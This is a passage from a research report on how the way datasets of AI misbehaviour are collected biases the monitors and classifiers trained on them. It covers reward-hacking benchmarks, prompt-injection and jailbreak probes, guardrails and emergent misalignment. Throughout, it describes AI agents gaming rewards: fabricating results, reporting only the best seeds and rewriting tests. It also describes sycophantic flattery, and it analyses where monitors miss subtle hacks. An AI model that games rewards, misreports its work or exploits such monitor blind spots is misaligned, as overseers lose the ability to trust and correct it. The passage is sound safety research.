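The claim that pleasing conduct goes unreported therefore held for ratings but not for complaints. A user who clicks a thumb is judging one reply, and a flattering reply is pleasant to read, whereas a user who complains may be judging a pattern across many replies. In this case the pattern had appeared suddenly, so users could compare the model with the one they had been using the week before. A model that had always flattered them would offer no such contrast and might draw fewer complaints. A single case can't settle this, especially since it became a case only after people complained, and pleasing misconduct that nobody minded would have left no episode to study.

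A developer can learn from complaints that a model is sycophantic, but complaints don't necessarily come with labelled conversations. Ratings do, but they miss sycophancy. Suppose wrong answers and flattering answers are equally common, and users give a thumbs-down to 4% of the wrong ones but 0.1% of the flattering ones. A collection of thumbs-down replies will then contain forty wrong answers for every flattering one. If the developer also uses thumbs-up replies as the benign class, flattering replies will be labelled benign, and a classifier trained on the dataset will learn to treat flattery as a sign of good conduct.

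Reports from relatives, like those in the survey of delusions and chatbot use, can fill some of this gap. A person whose chatbot agrees with their delusion may see nothing to report even when a relative does. But relatives can report only what they witness or hear about, so their reports still miss people who use a chatbot alone and tell nobody.

### Search by another model

HackBench, the reward-hacking benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch*, was built using models at almost every stage. Its builders ran GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 as agents on 13 machine-learning research tasks. The few natural hacks in their preliminary runs included fabricated results and reports of only the best-performing random seeds.

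Other collections contain far more hacking. *BenchShield* (2026), which proposes better record-keeping for the software that scores agents, reports hacks in 314 of 456 transcripts, or 69%. An operator cannot use either result to estimate how often agents hack in ordinary work, because both depend on the tasks, the instructions and the definition of a hack.

The builders screened for natural hacks with GPT-5.6 Sol, which read each transcript in eight chunks, because this set-up found the largest share of hacks in a pilot study. But a pilot can count only hacks that someone has already identified, so it can't reveal a kind that everyone has missed. Splitting a transcript may also hide a hack whose steps fall in different chunks.

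The hacks a screener misses affect the scores of every monitor that researchers later test on the benchmark. Suppose agents commit 100 conspicuous hacks and 100 subtle ones, and a screener finds 90 of the conspicuous hacks and 30 of the subtle ones. After the human audit, the benchmark has 120 hacks. Suppose also that two monitors are equally good overall. Monitor A catches 90% of conspicuous hacks and 30% of subtle ones, like the screener, while monitor B catches 30% of conspicuous hacks and 90% of subtle ones.

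| | Caught, of all 200 hacks | Caught, of the 120 in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 60% | 75% |
| Monitor B | 60% | 45% |

A looks much better than B on the benchmark, but an operator who already had A would gain more from adding B than another monitor like A. These figures assume that, within each kind of hack, a monitor is no more likely to catch a hack the screener found than one it missed. If A were the screener and made the same mistakes each time, it would catch all 120 hacks and appear perfect. The human audit can remove the screener's false alarms but can't add back the hacks the screener missed.

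HackBench's builders tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the finished benchmark, along with several other models that had helped to build it. Each model acted as a monitor and had to list the commands that made up the hack. The table gives recall (the share of those commands that the model listed) and F1 (which also penalises wrongly listed commands).

| Monitor | Part in building HackBench | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
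| Claude Opus 5 | none | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | none | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | screened for natural hacks | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | none | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | audited injected hacks | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ran as an agent, audited injected hacks | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | none | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | ran as an agent, injected hacks | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The two best monitors had no part in building HackBench, and the model that wrote its injected hacks came last, so helping to build the benchmark brought no obvious advantage. This is weak evidence because the models differ in ability and 128 of the 169 transcripts contain injected hacks, which no screener had to find. A separate score on the 41 natural hacks would be a much better check, but *Aligning Autoresearch* gives only averages over all 169 transcripts. Those averages also don't show whether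 natural hacks are harder to detect than injected ones.

The injected hacks are also biased. The builders drew each one from a list of eight categories, so the frequency of each category reflects their sampling rather than how often agents use such hacks. They identified some hacks by reading the code that scores a task. In one task, an agent has to improve how a simulated robot learns to hop, but the robot can earn about 1,000 points per attempt just by standing upright. People who study the scoring code can anticipate hacks that no agent has tried yet, but they will miss any they don't think of. GLM-5.2 then wrote the hacks into real transcripts, and two other models checked the results. People reviewed only the cases where those two disagreed, so a mistake that both models made would have stayed in.

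The mix of categories matters because some hacks are harder for monitors to detect than others. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which also uses synthetic hacks, found that leading models did significantly worse on hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than on those visible in the form of the code. The same monitor would therefore score higher on a benchmark with more hacks that are visible in the form of the code.

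HackBench also contains no transcripts without hacks. It can therefore measure how often a monitor wrongly flags an innocent command in a run that includes a hack, but not how often it wrongly flags an honest run. An operator would need the second rate to estimate how many false alarms to expect, because most runs may be honest.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does without a screener. It plants opportunities to hack inside existing environments and uses a program to check whether an agent takes them. The program doesn't depend on a model noticing anything suspicious, so it can count subtle uses of a planted loophole as reliably as blatant ones, but it misses hacks that the designers didn't plan for.

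Transcripts may not contain enough information to label the hacks found in them, even if the search is perfect. *BenchShield* reports that for almost every attempted hack, the ordinary records of the run didn't show whether it had affected the reward. Determining this required checking the environment for weaknesses and logging more while the agent ran. A dataset that keeps only transcripts therefore can't always distinguish successful hacks from failed ones, and two careful annotators might label the same run differently if only one of them counts failed attempts as hacks.

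### Which questions researchers ask

Researchers also shape a dataset when they decide what to ask a model. One clear example is research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, with GPT-4o. Their best-known results come from eight open-ended questions that they picked afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. They also pre-registered 48 questions, fixing the list before they saw the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the misalignment rate was 20% on the eight questions and 6% on the 48.

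Choosing questions by their results can raise the rate in two ways. Some questions will have drawn bad answers by luck, and their rates would fall if they were asked again, while others really do provoke misaligned answers. Questions of the second kind probably account for at least part of the gap, because the effect varies across questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on an evaluation question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

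Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with several sets of questions. Training on insecure code raised misalignment by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions), and 13.4 on their own set of 240 prompts. The measured effect varied by a factor of 1.7 depending on the test.

Schreiber and Goldstein's benchmark has 240 prompts, all unfinished sentences, with 30 in each of eight categories such as power-seeking and deception. People wrote the first examples, a language model produced variations, and people filtered the results. Schreiber and Goldstein say that the benchmark eliminates potential selection effects. It does avoid picking prompts for their striking answers, but it isn't a sample of what users ask, and its categories reflect a synthesis of 13 works on AI risk. The wording can also steer an answer.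 They consider the prompt "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" neutral, but it invites thoughts of revenge more readily than most things people type into a chatbot.

Only two of the 12 open-source models tested showed the effect consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Someone who collected examples from smaller models might conclude that there was little to detect.

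The eight provocative questions produce more misaligned answers for a training set. A thousand answers at a 20% rate contain 200 misaligned ones, while a thousand at 6% contain 60. But all 200 would be answers to the same eight questions, so a classifier trained on them might learn to recognise misaligned answers on only a few subjects. The 60 answers are more varied. The two rates aren't enough to determine which set would train the better classifier, so this would have to be tested.

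### Conduct that few questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how often six popular benchmarks test the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU AI Act's code of practice, which sets out how developers should assess the risks of the most powerful models. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched each of the benchmarks' 194,955 questions to every capability or tendency that the question seemed to test.

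| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Suggesting or facilitating illegal activity | 1,353 |
| Conflict with human intentions or values | 813 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Resisting changes to its goals or seeking power | 15 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
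| Copying or modifying itself | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

Another breakdown in the same paper gives slightly different figures for some categories, by up to about 3%, which doesn't affect the pattern.

The large question counts make the benchmarks look better than they are. Most of the questions about false statements come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Many of the 813 questions on human intentions and values test knowledge of ethical theories. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies about 96% of the questions on bias, so work on bias inherits its choice of nine protected characteristics and its mainly Western outlook.

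The zeros are harder to interpret, because Prandi and colleagues selected their benchmarks too. They surveyed the tests that five large developers used, kept those that seemed relevant to the code, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions. Most of the resulting six benchmarks are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which are unlikely to cover evading oversight. They list SecureBio as a benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but leave it out of the six. This omission probably helps explain why they found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their figures support criticism of relying on popular general benchmarks, but are much weaker evidence about the specialised collections that developers use to train monitors.

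Using Gemini to label the questions has the same weakness as using a model to screen examples. Gemini's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, with scores of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a sample of that size would include few or no questions from the rarest categories, so the agreement is little evidence that Gemini would have recognised a question on evading oversight if there had been one.

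If a category really has no examples, that is a bigger problem than having only a few, because a developer can give extra weight to 31 questions on hacking but would have no questions on collusion to weight.

### The precedent of abusive-language datasets

The closest precedent for these problems comes from research on abusive posts online. Abuse is rare in a random sample of posts, so dataset builders often searched for topics or words that tend to attract it, a method called focused sampling. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer examined the effect on popular datasets in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019). They found that topic words and the habits of a few authors had become proxies for abuse. Classifiers associated even innocuous topics such as sport with abusive language, because the abusive posts in their training data happened to discuss them.

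Wiegand and colleagues found that classification scores from earlier work fell sharply under more realistic conditions that reduced the bias. The problem was more noticeable in datasets made by focused sampling than in those made by random sampling. It was also worse in datasets with more implicit abuse, which contains no abusive words. A classifier can't detect such abuse from a list of insults, so it is more likely to rely on the topic or the author. In a later paper, *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argued that existing datasets make this kind of abuse difficult to learn, and proposed dividing it into subtypes and collecting data for each. Covert misbehaviour by AI systems may pose a similar difficulty, since it too lacks the obvious signs that make other cases easy to find and label.

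The datasets with focused and random samples also differed in where their text came from. When other researchers applied both sampling strategies to a single large dataset, they found that the text's origin could matter more than the sampling method. Some of the damage attributed to focused sampling may therefore come from differences between the platforms or communities where the posts appeared. An auditor comparing two misbehaviour datasets faces the same difficulty, because the datasets usually differ in the model, the task and the annotators as well as in how their builders searched for examples.

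Besides counting, Wiegand and colleagues measured how classifiers performed when the bias was smaller, which let them show harm. A count alone shows only that a sample is skewed, and a skewed sample can be harmless for a given purpose. For example, when Ganguli and colleagues controlled for prolific workers and for differences in workers' skill, their main comparisons between models didn't change significantly.

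Whether a skew harms a classifier depends partly on the benign examples, which audits of misbehaviour often leave out. Anthropic's preference model learned from pairs of replies to the same message, so a worker's favourite topic or template appeared on both sides of each pair and couldn't indicate which reply was worse. If a developer combined the same attacks with ordinary emails as the benign class, the template would predict the label almost perfectly. An audit of the attacks alone would describe both training sets identically, including their reliance on the same 50 prolific workers.

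## Experiments that hold out a whole data source

An audit can show that a dataset is skewed, but only a test on a held-out source can show whether a classifier trained on that dataset still works on examples collected in another way.

### How the test works

Suppose a researcher has five sources, A to E, with their labels in a common format. She trains a classifier on B, C, D and E and tests it on A, then repeats this with a new classifier for each of the other sources, leaving out one at a time. For comparison, she runs ordinary cross-validation, in which she shuffles the examples from all five sources together, splits them into five parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. If the classifiers do much better in cross-validation, some of what they learned works only on sources they have seen.

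Cross-validation can't reveal selection bias because all five parts of the data went through the same selection. The factor r(x), by which selection distorts the odds of misbehaviour, is the same in the training parts and the test part, so a shortcut learned from the training parts also works on the test part. Collecting more data in the same way only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on cases selected that way.

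In Countdown-Code, one of the datasets in the reward-hacking benchmark RH-Detect, a model has to solve arithmetic puzzles but can also rewrite the test that checks its answers. Quan and colleagues label a transcript as a hack exactly when one particular check is missing from the rewritten test. A classifier that searched only for that check would label every transcript in a random test split correctly, but it would be useless for detecting any other hack.

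The researcher also has to decide what counts as one source. Fomin merged a small dataset called Gandalf into mosscap because both use the same system prompt about guarding a password. If he had kept them separate, a classifier tested on one would have been trained on the other, which contains attacks against the same password. Separate sources can also share individual prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the items in his pool were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, so a held-out benign dataset was not entirely new to the classifier. He expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap. Quan and colleagues compared a fingerprint of every prompt to keep identical prompts from appearing in both training and test data. Their check doesn't catch paraphrases, and the language model they trained may already have been exposed to some of the sources in earlier training.

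Benign test examples also have to come from an unseen source, or the classifier can do well on them by recognising a familiar dataset. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a test with nine sources of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Four sources are used for training and five for testing, and all 100 benign test prompts come from one of the five test sources. A single split like this needs fewer training runs than leaving out each source in turn, but the result depends on how the sources are divided.

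The held-out source should not influence choices such as where to set the threshold or which version of the classifier to keep. Quan and colleagues followed this rule. For each additional model, Fomin chose which layer to read based on the layer's average accuracy on held-out datasets, which probably makes his held-out scores for those models slightly too high.

### Fomin's prompt classifiers

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails, web pages or other material that an AI agent reads. His main classifier is a logistic regression on activations taken at the end of the user's message from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

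This probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 on held-out datasets, where it misranked pairs of malicious and benign prompts about 22 times as often. The other three models tested were also less accurate on held-out datasets.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Held-out AUROC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
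| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four models scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so a developer could not have learned from those scores that the Qwen probes transfer much less well. The two smallest models had the largest gaps between cross-validation and held-out scores, but performance did not keep improving with size. Llama-3.3-70B, which Fomin tested only on held-out datasets, reached 0.910.

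Some of the gap may come from pooling the scores. Each held-out dataset has its own classifier, and one classifier may give most attacks scores near 0.9 while another gives them scores near 0.1. Pooling can then rank attacks from one dataset below harmless prompts from another, even if each classifier ranks its own dataset correctly. This hardly matters in cross-validation, where the five classifiers train on nearly the same data. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another, so the classifiers' scales did differ. But ranking was also poor within some datasets. On the held-out datasets that contain both classes, AUROC ranged from 0.994 for safeguard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of prompt injections.

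The gap also varied widely when Fomin measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. Five datasets besides mosscap came with official test sets, so he could compare accuracy with and without each dataset in training.

| Dataset | In training | Held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
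| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |

As with mosscap, the two columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts. A small gap doesn't always mean good performance. The probe was wrong on about one in five deepset prompts even after training on that dataset.

Every Enron email is benign, so the false alarm rate works out to 0.8% with Enron in training and 17.4% without it. This is probably because most of the emails left in the pool without Enron come from datasets of prompt injections, so the email format itself predicts an attack. With Enron included, the format is much weaker evidence. Fomin didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, leaving out a source also changes how biased the remaining pool is. The test then makes the finished classifier look worse than it would be, since that classifier would train on all the sources.

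The pool's single-class datasets might explain the gap, so Fomin looked separately at the datasets that contain both classes. The average loss in accuracy on these was 12.5 points, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, so the gap isn't confined to single-class test sets. However, the probes were presumably still trained on single-class datasets and could have learned shortcuts from them.

When Fomin held out InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. The selection in the data was the same in both cases, so the damage it does must depend heavily on the model whose activations the probe reads.

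Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and could benefit from the paper's favourable comparison of his probes with Meta's guardrails on several kinds of attack. However, the gap counts against his own probes, and others can check it because he used public datasets and released his code.

### Did shortcuts cause the gap?

To test whether a probe could recognise the datasets, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. Its inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time with these features and 89.1% of the time with raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

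This shows that the information needed for a shortcut is available, but not that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it. A classifier could tell mosscap from Enron by content alone.

Fomin's retention metric is a more direct measure of dependence on particular datasets. A linear probe gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature counts towards "malicious". Fomin trained the probe once on all the datasets and again without each one in turn. For each feature j,

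retention of j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 when one dataset is left out and 0.06 when another is left out. Its retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depended on the second dataset. A negative retention means the feature counted towards the opposite label when some dataset was left out.

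Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and Llama's would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. The other six were active much more often on malicious prompts, so a developer who checked only for that difference would have thought they were sound.

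Low retention doesn't necessarily make a feature a shortcut in this report's sense. Mosscap is the only dataset in Fomin's pool that consists of attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detects such attempts would lose most of its weight without mosscap, so it would count as a shortcut based on retention even though it detects something harmful. Mosscap accounts for six of Llama's shortcuts, more than any other dataset.

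Fomin removed all the shortcuts he had identified, which should have improved transfer if they caused the gap. The average AUROC on held-out datasets containing both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866, with a rise of 2.8 points on deepset and a fall of 2.4 on jayavibhav. He concludes that other features compensated, and says he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. But his conference abstract introduces the same analysis as a way to understand why the classifiers fail to generalise.

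The signals for source and harm may be too mixed for this kind of removal to work. Fomin found that 9.2% of the malicious-prompt probe's weight lay along the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Seven attempts to make the probes less dependent on the dataset also failed to close the gap.

Fitting a probe less closely to its training data does not reliably reduce the performance it loses on unseen sources. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) tested probes on held-out sources, using seven safety benchmarks and nine language models. Probes that separate the classes by their average activations did worse than fitted probes when training covered all seven benchmarks, but matched them on unseen benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.889 for both. In Fomin's test, however, a related method classified 76.0% of held-out prompts correctly, against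 81.8% for logistic regression, and did much worse on two sets of prompt injections.

### Reward-hacking detectors

Fomin couldn't compare the trained probe with an untrained one, because a probe can't classify anything without training. A language model can judge a transcript without special training, so Quan and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on five sources of reward hacking and tested both versions on a sixth. They held out each of the six sources in turn and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

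| Held-out source | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| Countdown-Code | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| Matonski | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

This is evidence that a classifier's performance can improve on a source left out of its training data. But the whole average gain comes from Jozdien, a set of hacked coding problems and literary questions named after its creator, and the average change across the other five sources is slightly negative. The gains on Matonski and TRACE are also about the same size as the variation between random seeds, or smaller.

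These detectors had better training data than Fomin's probes in one respect. Hacks make up between 46% and 52% of the examples in each of the six sources, so knowing the source barely helps to predict the label. Even so, much of what the model learned was specific to the sources. When Quan and colleagues instead trained it on all six sources and tested it on new examples from the same six, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with an average of 0.895 on held-out sources. The difference of about 0.1 is only a rough estimate, because the first figure pools the sources and the second averages over them.

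The loss on School of Reward Hacks is hard to explain by the kind of misbehaviour. Like Jozdien, it contains short tasks in which models exploit style criteria or evaluations. Yet training that included School of Reward Hacks coincided with a large gain on Jozdien, while training that included Jozdien coincided with a large loss on School of Reward Hacks. One possible reason is that holding out School of Reward Hacks let the model learn to predict many of the training labels from the prompts. That source has both a hack and an honest answer for most of its prompts, so those prompts don't reveal the label, and without it only Matonski's 100 examples came in such pairs. Alternatively, the training set may have been too small, since removing this source left only 2,354 examples. Quan and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

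Another experiment used the same held-out source but a different training method. The model wrote out its reasoning and a probability, and its reward depended only on how close the probability was to the true label. AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose by 0.018, but this gain came from a single run and wasn't statistically significant. The earlier large drop didn't recur, which suggests that it depended on the training method as well as the data.

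Fine-tuning also made the detector's probabilities less reliable, which AUROC does not measure. On Matonski, AUROC rose slightly, but accuracy at the usual threshold fell from 93.0% to 82.7% because the scores had shifted. Averaged over the six sources, the log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.550 to 1.373. An operator who used the probabilities to decide which transcripts to review would therefore see more confident mistakes, even though the detector ranked cases better on average.

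Transfer failed completely between two formats. RH-Detect also contains multiple-choice questions, in which the misbehaviour is choosing, for example, an answer that flatters the user.

| Training | AUROC on free text | AUROC on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free text | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple choice | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Training on one format raised AUROC almost to 1 on that format and lowered it to about chance or below on the other. The formats also contain different kinds of misbehaviour, and the free-text examples include no sycophancy. Even so, a near-perfect score on multiple-choice questions about misconduct is no evidence that a detector will recognise misconduct in a transcript.

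### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues held out kinds of misbehaviour rather than strictly sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to monitor responses from AutoMonitor-Bench, training it on various parts of a separate set of 153,581 examples. Training on insecure code cut the miss rate on insecure code to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 0.03, but raised the miss rate on specification gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on all the data still left a miss rate of 0.70 on specification gaming, which Yang and colleagues describe as unseen in training.

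A miss rate can rise because a monitor has become worse at telling misbehaviour from benign conduct or because it has become less likely to flag anything. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger Qwen3-8B, and the results help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows the percentage of specification gaming cases in code that each version flagged, and the percentage of their benign counterparts that it flagged.

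| Training data | Misbehaviour flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 46.6% |
| Insecure code | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 84.8% | 79.0% |
| All | 22.1% | 0.7% |

The untrained monitor missed fewer cases mainly because it flagged about half of everything. If an operator discarded its flags at random until only 1% of benign responses were still flagged, she would keep about one flag in 47 and catch 1.2% of the misbehaviour. The monitor trained on insecure code catches 10.1% at the same false alarm rate. By this comparison, training on insecure code made the monitor better at separating specification gaming from benign code, and training on all the data helped more. Both trained monitors still missed most of the misbehaviour, so the practical problem that Yang and colleagues identify remains. The monitor trained on sycophancy made the opposite error,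 missing very few cases but flagging nearly everything.

The test set's rule for accepting examples probably made transfer harder. Yang and colleagues created examples of specification gaming by adding misleading cues to existing tasks, such as the promise of a bonus for finishing quickly. They counted a response as misbehaviour if it followed the cue and as benign if it matched the reference answer. Every accepted case of gaming is paired with a benign response to the same request, so a monitor can't infer the label from the request. The training data didn't have to come in pairs, so a monitor could learn that certain requests usually go with misbehaviour, which wouldn't help on the test.

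Yang and colleagues filtered the sycophancy cases even more narrowly. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without a misleading hint and switched to the hint's wrong answer when they added it. If five attempts failed to produce both responses, they dropped the question. Passing this filter is good evidence that the hint caused the error, but the filter also excludes every question the model couldn't answer by itself, and users may be most exposed to sycophantic answers on those questions.

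### Guardrails on public and unseen prompts

Developers often use a guardrail that someone else trained, without knowing exactly which datasets it was trained on. They can't leave out a source and retrain it, but they can compare its accuracy on published prompts with its accuracy on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports such a comparison, with 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guardrail on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones, where four of the other eight guardrails did better.

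These drops are partly due to the different mix of labels in the two sets. The public set had about 500 benign prompts and the new set had only ten. A guardrail that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points with no change in its behaviour.

Estimating the share of harmful prompts each guardrail caught, using the reported accuracies, removes the effect of the mix. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones, depending on how many of the ten benign prompts it classified correctly, so its decline is real. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy also fell sharply, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but almost entirely because the new set had a smaller share of benign prompts. It caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.

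The margin of error on the 145 new prompts is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard-8B's decline. The study's author suggests that guardrails may have memorised the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that overfitting to a style of prompt, a change in the kind of prompt or real differences in ability could also produce the gap. Memorisation differs from selection bias because it could inflate a benchmark score even if the benchmark were a perfect sample of harmful requests. The author also wrote the new prompts himself, and says that this may have favoured attacks he expected to succeed. If so, the new set is also a selected sample, biased towards prompts that guardrails miss, and accuracy on real traffic could be well above 33.8%.

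### Differences between sources other than selection

One objection to all these studies is that their sources also differ in task, length and labelling, so a classifier could transfer badly between them even if each source were a perfect sample of its own population.

The objection doesn't matter much to an operator who only wants to know whether a classifier will work on unfamiliar material. Real use will also differ from the training data in several ways, so a large drop in performance is a warning whatever caused it. The cause matters much more to a developer deciding what to fix, because better sampling won't help if the problem is inconsistent labels.

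Differences in labelling between sources can make a good classifier look bad. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a held-out set of 42,899 responses from four language models to 1,400 prompts from two benchmarks. The labels come from the benchmarks and describe only the prompts. If a model refuses a harmful request, its refusal is still labelled harmful, and a judge that correctly classified it as harmless would be marked wrong.

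In the RH-Detect experiments, Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B after cutting the middle out of any transcript longer than 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their counts of shortened training examples imply that they cut nearly every transcript from TRACE, a set of long coding sessions. The missing text may have contained some of the hacks, so the fine-tuned detector's AUROC of 0.742 on TRACE doesn't measure transfer alone.

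Quan and colleagues' tests of models they had not trained for the task give a rough idea of how much harder some sources are than others. They gave six commercially available models the transcripts from all six sources without saying which source each came from. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had a pooled AUROC of 0.962. One model was withdrawn before it could judge MALT. Of the five that judged every source, the best four were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two sources in which agents use tools over many steps, than on the other four sources. The share of hacks they caught was also 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE.

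Quan and colleagues had not trained these models on any of the sources, so shortcuts learned from the pool can't explain the drop. Whatever caused it could also lower the accuracy of a probe or fine-tuned detector. Quan and colleagues treat the result as descriptive, because MALT and TRACE differ from the other sources in length, format, type of hack and the way researchers elicited and checked the behaviour. The fifth model, GPT-5 Nano, which flagged 35% of benign cases overall, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE, so even the ranking of sources by difficulty depends on the detector.

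Comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning largely controls for differences in difficulty between sources, because each source is equally hard for both. Fine-tuning raised AUROC on free-text cases by 0.214 when the test examples came from the training sources, but by an average of only 0.036 when they came from a held-out source. The two test sets aren't identical, but the difference is too large to dismiss, and the general difficulty of the sources can't account for it. Some of what the model learned could still be legitimate knowledge of a task, such as what cheating looks like in an arithmetic puzzle.

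To test how much of the gap came from a mismatch in the type of attack, Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets. If the mismatch caused most of the gap, accuracy should have fallen sharply without other datasets of the same type. For plain harmful requests, it fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. But it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% for jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% for injections hidden in other material, so training on other datasets of the same type had hardly helped for these two categories. Results also varied widely among datasets of harmful requests. When Fomin held out each dataset separately, the probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

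Fomin attributes much of this variation to the formatting, style and structure of individual datasets. This is consistent with the collection process shaping what a classifier learns, but his categories are broad enough that tasks still differ within them. One injection dataset, for example, has instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, and another has them in the output of shopping or search tools. Isolating the effect of selection would take two sources that share the same tasks, model and labelling rules and differ only in how the examples were found.

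## Experiments that compare instructed with spontaneous misbehaviour

Experimenters can come closer to isolating the effect of the collection process by changing only the instructions given to the people or models that produce the examples.

### A randomised trial from question answering

The cleanest experiment of this kind tested reading comprehension. In adversarial collection, people try to write questions that a model answering live will get wrong, much as red-teamers do. Researchers hoped that models trained on such questions would rely less on shortcuts. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions with or without a model to fool.

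The 741 people who wrote questions drew on the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. One group worked against the model BERT, another against ELECTRA, and the third had no model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Those working against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

The team then built training sets of about 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions from each passage. The table shows how RoBERTa, a model that no worker had tried to fool, performed after training on three of these sets. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the datasets in each column.

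| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |

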